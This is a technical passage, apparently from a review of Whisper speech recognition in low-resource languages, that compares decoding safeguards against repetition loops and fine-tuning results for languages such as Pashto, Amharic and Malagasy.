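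| Copies of "emiti" | Characters | Compressed bytes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35 | 17 | 2.06 |
| 7 | 41 | 17 | 2.41 |
| 20 | 119 | 17 | 7.00 |

The seventh copy pushes the ratio just over the limit. A short sentence with few repeats has a ratio of about 1.

The formula's sensitivity to repetition varies by script. Wolfram's *Whisper-V1 Multilingual Nets*, another implementation of the procedure, counts bytes in the original text instead of characters. The two counts are the same for English, but an Amharic letter takes three bytes. When the Amharic word *selam* is repeated, the formula's result exceeds 2.4 after six copies if the software counts bytes, but only after 14 if it counts characters. Both versions detect a loop that runs to the token limit, but the character version misses more short loops.

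Speech that is actually repetitive can also fail the test. If somebody says "hey" ten times, the correct transcript has 39 characters and compresses to 14 bytes, a ratio of 2.79. The software then rejects it and tries again.

### What a higher temperature does

At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to 1, and picks a token at random using these probabilities.

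If the repeated token in a loop has a probability of 51 percent and the end token 49 percent, a temperature of 0.2 gives the end token a 45 percent chance at every step, so the loop soon ends. If the repeated token has a probability of 99 percent, a temperature of 0.2 makes practically no difference. Even at 1.0, about one attempt in ten would run through all 224 tokens.

Randomness can also replace correct words. GDELT Project's *experiments with whisper asr model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback* quotes Whisper's creators, who acknowledge that text from the last retries is less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct. The retries make results differ between runs, and Whisper may need to decode one window six times. GDELT turned off the retries for a broadcast to get stable output, and repeated text then replaced more than half of the transcript.

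### The silence check

Whisper treats a segment as silence only if its no-speech probability is above the threshold and its transcript also fails the log-probability test, according to the settings page of Replicate, a company that hosts models. If Whisper outputs "thank you" over silence and assigns high probability to those words, the text stays in the transcript.

A mistake in OpenAI's code once let loops through as well. SemanticDiff's *Bugfix* shows the correction. The earlier code skipped the retries whenever a window was probably silent, even if its text had failed the compression test. A later step kept that text unless its log probability was also low, so a loop over near-silence could enter the transcript if its log probability was high enough.

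### Measured gains in English

Radford and colleagues added the measures one at a time and calculated the average WER over seven collections of long English recordings, such as TED talks, podcasts and earnings calls.

| Decoding | Average WER |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 11.0 percent |
| With five beams | 10.6 percent |
| With the temperature retry | 10.6 percent |
| With the silence check | 10.2 percent |
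| With the previous window's text | 10.0 percent |
| With the limit on the first time marker | 10.0 percent |

Adding the retry to beam search did not change the score on any collection in this test. Context from the previous window lowered the WER on five collections but raised it from 4.61 to 6.16 percent on clips from a late-night comedy show.

These gains are small because Whisper rarely fails badly in English. They don't indicate how much the same measures would help with Pashto, where Whisper produces far more loops.

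Radford and colleagues also compared greedy decoding with beam search plus the retry on 14 collections of short English clips. Beam search and the retry lowered the average WER from 24.1 to 21.7 percent for Whisper-tiny and from 12.1 to 11.8 percent for large-v2. But they raised Whisper-medium's WER from 36.0 to 43.0 percent on meetings recorded with a distant microphone.

### Two sets of scores for Pashto

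Both OpenAI and Rahman tested Whisper on the Pashto part of FLEURS:

| Model | OpenAI | Rahman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 105.6 percent | 297.0 percent | 191.4 points |
| base | 99.0 percent | 118.2 percent | 19.2 points |
| small | 92.9 percent | 100.6 percent | 7.7 points |
| medium | 119.4 percent | 204.6 percent | 85.2 points |
| large-v2 | 93.7 percent | 95.7 percent | 2.0 points |

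Rahman used greedy decoding without retries, while OpenAI almost certainly used beam search with the retry for Pashto. OpenAI's multilingual table doesn't include the decoding method, but its English FLEURS scores for all six models exactly match those the paper lists elsewhere for beam search with the retry. Whisper-tiny, for instance, has 12.4 percent in both places, compared with 13.7 percent for greedy decoding. The English scores on another collection, VoxPopuli, match in the same way.

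Even with both safeguards on, large-v2 also wrote enough surplus text to push its word error rate above 100 percent on 13 languages. Whisper-medium did the same on Amharic, where its word error rate was 229.3 percent.

The two studies also normalized the text differently. OpenAI replaced all vowel marks with spaces, while Rahman unified variant letter codes and removed punctuation and the strokes that stretch Arabic letters. Replacing vowel marks probably matters less in Pashto than in Hindi, because Pashto writers normally leave them out. Garbled output may contain many vowel marks, but replacing them with spaces would tend to create extra words and raise OpenAI's error rates, which are lower than Rahman's.

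*Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages* reports a word error rate of 170.0 percent from a new run of Whisper-medium that kept the marks. This is 50.6 points above OpenAI's figure, but the post doesn't give the decoding settings, so the difference could come from normalization, decoding or both.

Decoding is still the best explanation for most of the gap. The gap is very large for tiny and medium, which produced the most surplus text under greedy decoding, and close to zero for large-v2. Rahman's check with five beams doesn't contradict this, because it covered only large-v3, which had little surplus text to remove.

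Others have also had trouble reproducing OpenAI's numbers. In the discussion *About google/fleurs/af_za*, the user lypspeech reported a WER of 95 on Afrikaans, where OpenAI had published 36.7. Another user suspected that a loop was the cause.

A controlled test would use one model, such as Whisper-medium, on the 512 Pashto clips, with the language token set to Pashto every time. Only the decoding would change:

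- greedy
- greedy with the retry
- five beams
- five beams with the retry

The two versions with the retry would need several runs each because of the random sampling. Scoring every transcript with both normalizers would separate the two effects. The test should also report insertions, CER and the share of transcripts in Pashto script. Rahman has published the benchmark code, so the test would not be a large project.

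### Setting the language token

Setting the language token prevents Whisper from misidentifying the language. It adds no computing time and can help a great deal when the model already transcribes the language well, as with accented English.

For a poorly supported language such as Pashto, a fair test requires the correct language token, but the token can't make up for what the model never learned.

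Setting the language token also requires knowing the language in advance. In the Malaysian speech that Zolkepli works with, a sentence may switch between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil, so no single token is right.

### Banning repeated phrases

Some decoding software can forbid repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. With n set to 3, the software checks the last two tokens before each step, finds where the same pair occurred earlier, and sets the probability of any token that followed it to zero. This prevents loops, because a loop would have to repeat an n-gram.

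A ban forces the model to output something else, which may be no closer to the speech. The improvement in the study of dysarthric speakers doesn't show how much a ban alone helps, because the researchers combined the ban with beam search and a length limit.

The ban also blocks correct text. Malay forms many plurals by doubling a word, such as *orang-orang* ("people"). If the doubled word takes at least three tokens, the model can write it only once per transcript.

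The damage may be much greater in scripts that Whisper's tokenizer splits into bytes. If every Amharic letter takes three tokens, a ban on repeating any three-token sequence stops any letter from appearing twice. A setting that is harmless in English could therefore make a correct Amharic transcript impossible. Banning only longer sequences reduces the problem but lets short loops run longer.

Any test of such a ban has to penalize missing repeats as well as extra ones. Zolkepli points out that a score that penalizes only extra repeats would favour a model that deletes repeated speech.

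### Capping the length of the output

A loop can't grow beyond the token limit, so a lower limit reduces insertions. The limit can be scaled to the length of the clip. If a four-second clip has ten words and the model loops on a one-token word, the usual limit of 224 tokens gives a WER of 2,240 percent. A limit of eight tokens per second stops the output after 32 words, which gives a WER of 320 percent. If the limit happened to stop the output after ten words, the WER would be at most 100 percent.

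The transcript would then be ten copies of one wrong word. Every measure that only removes text has this weakness, because it doesn't correct the words that remain. Cutting the output to the length of the reference always brings a clip's WER down to 100 percent or less, even if every remaining word is wrong.

A filter that deleted all of Whisper-medium's Pashto transcripts of Common Voice clips would lower the WER by 78 percent, from 461.2 to 100 percent, but leave the reader with no transcript. To get well below 100 percent, a model has to recognize more words correctly. SeamlessM4T scored 39.7 percent on the same clips, so it must have got at least 60 percent of the words right.

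Removing surplus text has some value, even if it leaves a blank line, because an invented paragraph might mislead readers. But the drop in WER measures how much text was removed, so the number of correct words would be a better guide to whether recognition improved.

A token limit that suits English can cut off transcripts in other languages. A common English word takes little more than one token, while the Amharic word *selam* may take nine. Even 224 tokens could be too few for a full 30-second window of Amharic. Each letter usually stands for a syllable, so a person speaking five syllables a second would need about 150 letters. At two tokens per letter, 224 tokens would hold only 112.

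### Removing audio without speech

Voice activity detection uses a separate, usually small model to find the parts of a recording that contain speech. The software passes only those parts to Whisper, which then has fewer silences to fill with invented text.

Zolkepli counted obvious failures, defined as clips in which large-v3 repeated a token at least six times in a row or wrote words where a detector found no speech. The rate was 54.70 percent in AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube audio, and 0.41 percent in GigaSpeech, whose YouTube and podcast audio is already cut to speech. The difference suggests how much cutting audio to speech before decoding might help, but it exaggerates the benefit because AudioSet is also noisier and clips cut to speech can hardly be counted under the second criterion.

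Removing silence around speech seems to matter much less. Zolkepli added two seconds of room tone before and after each of 6,267 synthesized phrases in 83 languages. The share that large-v3 transcribed correctly fell only from 69.8 to 68.5 percent.

Speech detection would help little on test sets such as FLEURS, where nearly every clip is somebody reading a sentence. A detector would correctly classify the Pashto clips as speech and pass them on, and Whisper would fail as before. Detection can also introduce errors, because any quiet speech that the detector misses never reaches Whisper.

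### Filtering known phrases

Barański and colleagues turned their collection of Whisper's hallucinations into a filter that searches the output after transcription and deletes any listed phrases. According to Zolkepli, their selected list has 294 entries, chosen from a full tally of more than 30,000.

A filter using Zolkepli's much longer list would blank about half of large-v3's transcripts of recordings without a voice and 72.1 percent of turbo's. It could also delete correct transcripts of short phrases, so it works best after voice activity detection.

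Phrase filters are least promising for long invented passages like those Whisper produced for Malagasy speech, because few are likely to recur word for word. Even among the 39,476 phrases that Zolkepli considered for speech synthesis, 35,594 had appeared only once.

### Adding a language model

The measures so far remove or prevent text. An external language model can help the decoder choose better text. de Zuazo, Navas and colleagues (2025), in *Whisper-LM*, add one to beam search and score each candidate c for the audio x like this:

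Q(c | x) = log P(c | x) + α · log P_LM(c) + β · (number of words in c)

The first term is Whisper's own log probability. P_LM is the probability that a separate model, trained only on text, assigns to the candidate. The weight α sets how much that model counts, and β offsets its bias toward short texts.

Suppose Whisper gives "the read book" a log probability of −2.0 and "the red book" −2.3, which are close because the two sound the same. The language model gives them −9 and −6. With α at 0.5, the totals are −6.5 and −5.3 before the word-count term. That term is equal for both because each has three words, so "the red book" scores higher.

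The researchers mainly used 5-gram models, which estimate each word's probability from the four words before it. They applied these models' scores only at the ends of words and only to candidates with at least four tokens, partly to avoid repetition and hallucination. To find α and β, they ran more than 100 trials per language with Whisper-tiny, then reused the values for the larger Whisper models to save computing time.

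The tests covered Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. The 5-gram language models lowered the error rate by up to 51 percent on speech from the collection used for fine-tuning and by up to 34 percent on other collections. Large language models gave smaller but more consistent gains.

These results came from fine-tuned models that could already transcribe the four languages fairly well, so they don't show how much a language model would help a Whisper version with a word error rate of 200 percent. The language model can only choose among the candidates Whisper produces. If all five are in Arabic letters or repeat in a loop, even a perfect model of written Pashto can't select a good transcript.

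Two details of the method could favour loops. A positive β adds to the score for every additional word. For large language models, de Zuazo and colleagues also replaced the probability of the whole text with that of the most likely next token. After several copies of a phrase, the next token is very easy to predict, so a loop might score well. The n-gram version avoids this second problem because it uses the probability of the text itself.

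A language model also needs a good deal of text in the language. Such text is often easier to find than transcribed speech, but it can be scarce for the smallest languages.

### Why some software lacks these settings

The thresholds and retries are part of the program that runs Whisper's network, so anyone who loads the same weights into different software may lose them.

Zolkepli gives the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers. It doesn't use Whisper's own decoding loop and has no settings for the no-speech threshold, compression ratio, log-probability threshold or previous window's text. Developers who use it have to write such checks themselves and retry failed windows.

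Cloudflare's hosted version of OpenAI's large-v3-turbo uses five beams by default and lets users change the decoding thresholds. It also offers voice activity detection, which users must turn on.

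## Fine-tuning on the target language

Changing the decoding settings can remove surplus text, but it doesn't improve the model's knowledge of the language. Fine-tuning can improve that knowledge by training the model further on recordings and transcripts in the language. About ten hours of speech is often enough to bring the WER far below 100 percent. Fine-tuning can also fail badly, and it can ruin the model's transcripts in other languages.

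### What fine-tuning changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Whisper-large-v3 has 1.55 billion of them. Fine-tuning starts from the released weights and repeats the same step, often thousands of times. The software gives the model a few clips with their references and calculates a loss. For one clip with audio x and reference tokens y₁ to yₙ, this is

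loss = −(1/n) · [log P(y₁ | x) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)]

The loss is low when the model gives the correct tokens a high probability. The software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate scales these shifts. If the rate is too low, the model learns little, and if it is too high, training can destroy what the model learned before fine-tuning.

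During fine-tuning, the decoder always receives the correct earlier tokens, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, such as repeating a word. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee transcripts without loops.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while partial methods freeze them and train a small addition. The best-known partial method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + B·A and trains only B and A. In Whisper-large-v3, a weight matrix in an attention layer is 1,280 by 1,280, or about 1.6 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have 20,480 weights, one eightieth as many as W.

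Qian and colleagues compared several methods on three of the languages that have no Whisper language token, using 7.5 to 12 hours of FLEURS speech for each. These are the WERs of large-v3:

| What the training changes | Share of weights | Irish | Asturian | Sorani Kurdish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 110.4 percent | 47.5 percent | 110.8 percent |
| The vector for one new language token | 0.00008 percent | 81.4 percent | 29.8 percent | 95.2 percent |
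| 20 vectors placed before the text | 0.001 percent | 74.9 percent | 19.4 percent | 61.4 percent |
| LoRA at rank 8 | 0.13 percent | 54.8 percent | 14.0 percent | 41.3 percent |
| All weights | 100 percent | 43.7 percent | 11.4 percent | 32.9 percent |

Adding a single new vector brought word error rates for Irish and Sorani Kurdish below 100 percent, so some of the surplus errors came from the lack of a suitable language token. The larger gains required changing more of the model.

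### Nineteen African languages

The largest test of fine-tuning on languages that Whisper barely covers uses WAXAL, a collection of recordings of people describing pictures. Diack and colleagues updated all of large-v3's weights separately for each of the 19 languages. They trained with a learning rate of 0.00001 for up to 20,000 steps of 32 clips each, stopping early if validation results stopped improving. The training and test clips had no speakers in common. They ran the training at least three times per language, for a total of 69 Whisper runs, and did the same with MMS and Google's Gemma 3n.

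| Model | Average WER before | Average WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 122.5 percent | 51.2 percent |
| Gemma 3n | 98.1 percent | 43.4 percent |
| MMS | 51.2 percent (17 languages) | 42.3 percent |

Before fine-tuning, large-v3 had a word error rate above 100 percent on 17 of the 19 languages. Afterwards, this was true only for Malagasy. The model's average character error rate fell from 69.8 to 21.0 percent, so fine-tuning did much more than remove surplus words.

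The zero-shot baseline slightly exaggerates the gain from fine-tuning, because Whisper had to detect the language itself. Olufemi and colleagues set the language token for the four WAXAL languages that have one, and large-v3 averaged a word error rate of 101.8 percent. It averaged 127.8 percent on the same four languages in the tests by Diack and colleagues. Differences in cleaning and scoring may explain some of that gap, but a user could probably have achieved much of the reduction without any training.

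Fine-tuned Whisper still has the worst average of the three models because of a few very high error rates. It beat fine-tuned MMS on eight of the 19 languages, including Oromo (26.9 percent) and Shona (29.0 percent), but its rates were 77.3 percent on Tigrinya, 93.1 on Amharic and 105.6 on Malagasy.

### How much speech it takes

Ten hours can be enough to end the worst failures. Dauvet, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Speech Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, fine-tuned large-v3 separately on FLEURS speech in ten low-resource languages and, for comparison, French. The average WER for the ten fell from 88.4 to 45.9 percent. Some of the results were:

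| Language | Hours of training speech | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | 6.3 | 84.5 percent | 33.7 percent |
| Malayalam | 10.0 | 138.9 percent | 44.9 percent |
| Yoruba | 10.0 | 105.7 percent | 68.7 percent |
| Hausa | 13.6 | 112.8 percent | 42.6 percent |
| French | 10.3 | 12.7 percent | 24.7 percent |

Large-v3 became worse at recognizing French after ten passes over a small collection of read sentences, apparently because this fine-tuning overwrote some of what the model had learned from thousands of hours of French speech.

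With even less data, the composition of the training set matters a lot. In *Whispering in Amharic*, Gete, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper-small on three datasets. The third, BDU, consists of noisy recordings from Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia.

| Training clips | WER on FLEURS | WER on Common Voice | WER on BDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 698 from Common Voice | 103.2 percent | 113 percent | 100.0 percent |
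| 3,609 from FLEURS | 39.1 percent | 72.0 percent | 77.9 percent |
| FLEURS and Common Voice | 31.7 percent | 59.4 percent | 75.8 percent |
| 10,875 from BDU | 99.6 percent | 97.6 percent | 96.8 percent |
| All three | 33.4 percent | 60.2 percent | 108.8 percent |

Fine-tuning on the 698 clips alone brought no improvement, even on Common Voice itself, but adding them to FLEURS lowered every error rate. Five passes over 698 clips in batches of 16 amount to only about 220 training steps, so the model may have needed more steps as well as more speech.

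Gete and colleagues offer another explanation, that FLEURS works because it was already in Whisper's original training data. This conflicts with Radford and colleagues, who used FLEURS as a zero-shot test. The BDU results also suggest a simpler problem, probably a fault in the transcripts or their preparation. BDU has the most clips, yet a model trained on it failed on BDU's own test set, and so did the model trained on all the data.

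It is hard to give a general rule for how error falls with hours of training speech. In the Shona experiment, going from 50 to 100 hours didn't help. Differences between languages can easily outweigh differences in hours. Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-small on the WAXAL languages and got error rates of 24.9 percent on Luganda with 37 hours, 72.9 percent on Ikposo with 82 hours and 43.4 percent on Tigrinya with 182 hours.

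Results also depend on how closely the training recordings match the test recordings. An Amharic model trained on 190 hours of people describing pictures had a word error rate of 29.8 percent on a sample of FLEURS. A Whisper-small model trained on fewer than 4,500 clips from FLEURS and Common Voice had a rate of 31.7 percent on the full FLEURS test set. The two studies normalized the text differently, but the 190 hours of spontaneous speech seem to have helped only slightly more than roughly a dozen hours of read speech.

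### The failure on Malagasy

An appendix by Diack and colleagues describes what happened to large-v3 on Malagasy. After fine-tuning, its WER was 110 percent. They classed 86.6 percent of the 2,290 test transcripts as repetitive, compared with 1.7 percent before, and only 14 transcripts had a WER below 30 percent. A typical output began correctly, with "Maro karazany ny zava maniry", and ended in "ny ny ny ny ny". (*Ny* is the Malagasy word for "the".)

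Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned much smaller Whisper models on the same collection. Whisper-small reached 18.8 percent on Malagasy and Whisper-tiny 24.0 percent.

The 110 percent in the appendix comes from an older division of the data, in which the same speaker could appear in both the training and the test clips. The researchers later redivided Malagasy and 12 other languages to prevent this, and the 105.6 percent in the main results, an average over nine runs, comes from the new division. The older division can't explain the failure, since familiar voices make a test easier and the failure persisted in the new one.

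Different scoring can't explain it either. Both teams tested the same unmodified MMS model on Malagasy, and it scored 41.7 percent in one study and 41.0 in the other. The remaining differences are in the training:

| | Large-v3 (Diack and colleagues) | Whisper-small (Olufemi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.55 billion | 242 million |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Clips per step | 32 | 32 |
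| Steps | up to 20,000 | 1,500 |
| Malagasy training clips | 18,526 | 18,526 |
| WER on Malagasy | 105.6 percent | 18.8 percent |

Olufemi and colleagues filtered out clips with suspect reference transcripts. This probably made little difference, because their Malagasy training, validation and test sets have exactly as many clips after cleaning as those in the other study's current split. Gemma and MMS also learned from the WAXAL training clips without trouble, reaching error rates of 22.8 and 33.1 percent.

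The hours that Diack and colleagues list imply an average Malagasy clip of 28 seconds, while the other paper's figures imply 18. If the longer average is right, many clips would exceed Whisper's 30-second window. The software would have cut off the excess audio, and the model would have trained on transcripts that included the missing words. The figures for Shona show nothing similar.

The failed model's learning rate was one tenth of the other model's, so overly large weight changes probably didn't cause the failure. The rate probably wasn't too low either, because the same rate worked for Shona and Lingala, which had fewer clips.

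**Decoding.** The small models used greedy decoding without any penalty for repetition. They had no safeguard that large-v3 could have lacked.

**Model size.** Large models don't always loop after fine-tuning, as Dauvet and colleagues' results with large-v3 show. The larger of the two small models did better. Size may still matter indirectly, since large models can be harder to train stably.

Unstable training is the best remaining explanation. The nine Malagasy runs have a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 20.9 points, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 27 points. The same calculation gives 0.6 points for Shona. Results also varied widely for Wolaytta, with a standard deviation of about 32 points, and Sidama, with about 17. Whisper-small beat large-v3 by more than 20 points on both. The same recipe evidently worked in some runs and failed in others. It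 is unclear why these languages were affected. Training both model sizes with both recipes, several times each on the same clips, would separate the possible causes.

The WER of 105.6 percent also overstates the failure. The average CER over the nine runs is 50.3 percent, so about half of the reference characters have a match in the output, some of them no doubt by chance. Many of the loops consist of one-letter words, as in "a a a a i i i i i", each of which counts as a whole word in the WER but adds little to the CER. Most loops must also have ended early, because the WER would have been many times higher if nearly nine in ten transcripts had filled the decoder's 448 tokens.

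Fine-tuning stopped large-v3 from writing Amharic in the wrong script, but 55.6 percent of the new transcripts contained replacement characters, the symbols that software shows for invalid bytes. Diack and colleagues blame the byte-based tokenizer. Whisper-small also builds Amharic letters from bytes, yet it reached a 29.6 percent error rate on the same collection, so the tokenizer alone can't explain the failure.

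### The errors that remain

Olufemi and colleagues asked native speakers of all 19 languages to check the output of Whisper-tiny, Whisper-small and a small MMS model for errors that remained after successful fine-tuning. For each model and language, the speakers compared 40 transcripts, 20 from the best quarter and 20 from the worst, with the audio. The speakers were volunteers without linguistic training. Those who spoke the same language worked together, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

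Only the Whisper models produced long repetition loops, which appeared in 14 of the languages but were rare. An automatic count over the full test sets found them in 1.2 percent of Whisper-tiny's transcripts and half as many of Whisper-small's.

MMS made errors that a reader can often correct. In Acholi, a language of Uganda and South Sudan, it split "kacato" into "ka cato" and wrote "ofarol" for "ovarol".

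Some of the volunteers suspected that special letters and accents caused many of the errors, but the researchers found no significant relation between the share of such letters and the error rate across the 17 languages in Latin script. Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana, was the hardest for every model. Its reference transcripts use two nearly identical letters for one vowel. Treating special vowel letters as plain ones, including both of these as u, lowered the WER by 10 to 13 points, but it was still about 60 percent.

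Fine-tuning can also cause a model to write in the wrong language. In one experiment, Whisper-small trained on Luganda without any language token produced long runs of English in 124 of 638 test clips, and its WER was 283 percent. Shorter training raised the count to 192 clips, so the problem was not simply too much training. The researchers' standard recipe reached a WER of 24.9 percent on the same language.

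### Scores on other recordings

A model fine-tuned on one dataset may do much worse on another. Rahman fine-tuned five Pashto models and tested them on FLEURS and Common Voice 24. XLS-R and W2V-BERT in the table are speech encoders, used here with CTC output.

| Model | Training data | WER on FLEURS | WER on Common Voice 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-base | Common Voice 20 | 59.0 percent | 35.0 percent |
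| Whisper-base | FLEURS | 61.0 percent | 71.0 percent |
| XLS-R | FLEURS | 51.9 percent | 70.7 percent |
| W2V-BERT | FLEURS | 35.4 percent | 32.5 percent |
| W2V-BERT | FLEURS, augmented | 35.1 percent | 35.1 percent |

The first model had a published WER of 14 percent on Common Voice 20. Its WER was two and a half times as high on a later Common Voice release and four times as high on FLEURS. Rahman attributes such gaps to the choice of test set and normalization, and notes that nobody documented exactly which clips the original test used.

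The unaugmented W2V-BERT model also has a published word error rate of about 14 percent. This is probably a mislabelled character error rate, since its CER on FLEURS is 13.8 percent.

Augmentation makes the training audio more varied, in this case by changing its speed and adding noise. Rahman concludes that it eliminates the loss on unfamiliar recordings, because the augmented model scored 35.1 percent on both FLEURS and Common Voice. But the same architecture had no loss without augmentation either. That version scored 2.9 points better on Common Voice than on FLEURS, and it beat the augmented model on Common Voice by 2.6 points. The architecture is a better explanation for why neither model did worse on unfamiliar recordings.

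The models fine-tuned on WAXAL kept much of their improvement on other datasets. Diack and colleagues report that large-v3's average WER on six languages in FLEURS fell from 104.7 to 59.0 percent, although the training speech was spontaneous and FLEURS contains read speech. On four languages in Common Voice, it fell from 128.1 to 68.2 percent. WER for Amharic stayed above 100 percent on both datasets.

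After fine-tuning, the larger model did better on the five FLEURS languages other than Amharic. Large-v3 had an average word error rate of 47.7 percent, while Whisper-small, as fine-tuned by Olufemi and colleagues, averaged 60.9 percent on samples of the same languages.

### What the model forgets

A multilingual model uses the same weights for every language, so training it on one can make it worse at the others. English tests may not reveal this damage. A version of Whisper-large-v2 that the company Mesolitica fine-tuned for Malay has a WER of 3.5 percent on English audiobooks, compared with 4.5 percent for the original. But when Zolkepli tested it on 58 FLEURS languages, its median CER was 105 percent, up from 9.7 percent, and only two languages had a CER below 15 percent.

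Zolkepli let the models detect the language, so language detection errors may have caused part of this damage. Setting the language token might recover some of the transcripts.

Fine-tuning on one language can do the most damage to related languages. Qian and colleagues found that fine-tuning large-v3 on Irish raised its WER on Welsh from 27.5 to 96.8 percent, while its WER on Spanish rose only from 2.8 to 4.1 percent. They measured which weights matter most for each language and found that Irish relied on many of the same ones as Welsh.

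Yet fine-tuning on one language can also help with a related one that the model was already failing on. Dauvet and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on each of five African languages separately and tested it on the other four. Training on Swahili lowered the average word error rate on the other four from 108.2 to 76.5 percent. Training on Luganda raised it from 92.0 to 117.6 percent, perhaps because the test languages then included Swahili, which Whisper had transcribed fairly well before fine-tuning.

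**Protecting important weights.** Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new language, θᵢ is a weight, and θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning. Fᵢ measures how much performance on the old language depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes changes to the weights. The penalty grows with Fᵢ, so a weight with Fᵢ close to zero can move freely.

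Qian and colleagues calculated F from Welsh speech and repeated the training on Irish. The error rate after training was 66.1 percent on Welsh instead of 96.8, and 47.0 percent on Irish instead of 43.7. The method protects a language only partially and requires recordings of that language.

LoRA stores its changes separately from the original weights, so switching them off restores the original model exactly. A service could keep one set of changes per language and load the right one, provided it knows the language in advance. While a set is active, though, recognition of other languages can still get worse. In Zolkepli's experiments with LoRA, every version did worse on the 58 FLEURS languages than the original large-v3.

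Dauvet and colleagues first trained large-v3 on five related languages together and then on the target alone. This worked about as well on the target as direct fine-tuning. For the African group, the average error rate on the four other languages was 49.6 percent, compared with 89.2 percent after direct fine-tuning. The Luganda model's average fell from 117.6 to 53.8 percent.

One model can also serve all the languages from the start. Olufemi and colleagues trained the autoregressive Omnilingual ASR on all 19 WAXAL languages at once, and its average WER was only 1.0 point higher than that of 19 separate models. This doesn't protect languages left out of training. When Malagasy was left out, the same model's WER on it rose from 28.5 to 75.5 percent.

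### Training the model to stay silent

Fine-tuning can also target hallucination directly. Developers add recordings of noise or music with empty transcripts, so the correct output is the end token straight after the control tokens. Mesolitica did this for its Malay version of large-v3-turbo. Zolkepli reports that the model writes words for 9.3 percent of everyday sounds, compared with 80.7 percent for the original turbo.

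The same model often outputs no text when somebody speaks, as it did for 58 percent of the clips with repeated speech. It transcribed 41.1 percent of short spoken phrases correctly, compared with 68.0 percent for turbo.

This can happen because training on an empty transcript raises the probability of the end token at the first step. The model could learn to raise it only for audio without a voice, but raising it for all audio also lowers the loss on clips with empty transcripts. If most of the training clips are like this, the higher loss on the rest has little effect on the total. The comparison with turbo doesn't prove that this is what happened, because Mesolitica also specialized the model in Malay and the phrases are in 83 languages.

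Zolkepli therefore ran a more controlled experiment that aimed to teach the model to write certain phrases when somebody says them but not in response to noise.

1. From the list of Whisper's known hallucinations, Zolkepli selected 3,882 phrases that Whisper had produced at least twice, such as "thank you for watching".
2. Speech synthesis software read them aloud, in several voices for many of the languages. After quality checks, 22,845 clips remained for training and 6,267 for testing.
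3. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 on two mixtures. One had 36,183 clips, 77 percent of them with an empty transcript. The other had the same clips plus the spoken phrases, which lowered the empty share to 47 percent.
4. Each mixture went through the same 33 training configurations, 30 with LoRA and three with full fine-tuning. This gave 33 matched pairs.

In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the spoken phrases reduced the words the model wrote for real recordings without a voice, with a median change of 11.8 percentage points. In 32 pairs, it also raised the share of spoken phrases that the model transcribed correctly, with a median gain of 18.6 points.

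Zolkepli presents one LoRA version, trained with the phrases, as the best:

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Words written on room tone | 61.9 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Words written on real recordings without a voice | 99.9 percent | 47.8 percent |
| Spoken phrases transcribed correctly | 69.8 percent | 82.7 percent |
| WER on English audiobooks | 3.5 percent | 4.1 percent |
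| Mean CER on 58 FLEURS languages | 30.5 percent | 39.8 percent |

The number of room-tone clips on which the model wrote words fell from 26 to one, out of 42. In the larger and more reliable test on real recordings, the model still wrote words on nearly half.

This version is also an unusual example of the method. It belongs to one of the two pairs in which adding the phrases *increased* the words written on real recordings, from 15.0 to 47.8 percent. The matching version without the phrases wrote fewer words but transcribed only 51.1 percent of the phrases correctly. Zolkepli also says nobody would ship a model with an English WER above 4.0 percent, and this version's is higher.

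The paired results are better evidence, but they don't show that the phrases themselves matter, because adding them also gave the model many more clips with speech. A third mixture with the same number of ordinary sentences instead would test whether other speech helps as much. The test phrases came from the same synthesis software as the training phrases, so some of the gain may come from familiar voices.

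In all 15 comparisons with the spoken phrases, adapting both the feed-forward and attention weights in Whisper's layers reduced unwanted words more than adapting the attention weights alone.

The method addresses only part of the problem for low-resource languages, because it trains the model to recognize when nobody is speaking, while Whisper's worst transcripts of Pashto and Amharic come from clear speech. The higher mean CER on FLEURS suggests that the training made multilingual transcription worse overall. Each run lasted only 1,000 steps, and Zolkepli leaves open whether longer training would reverse this decline.
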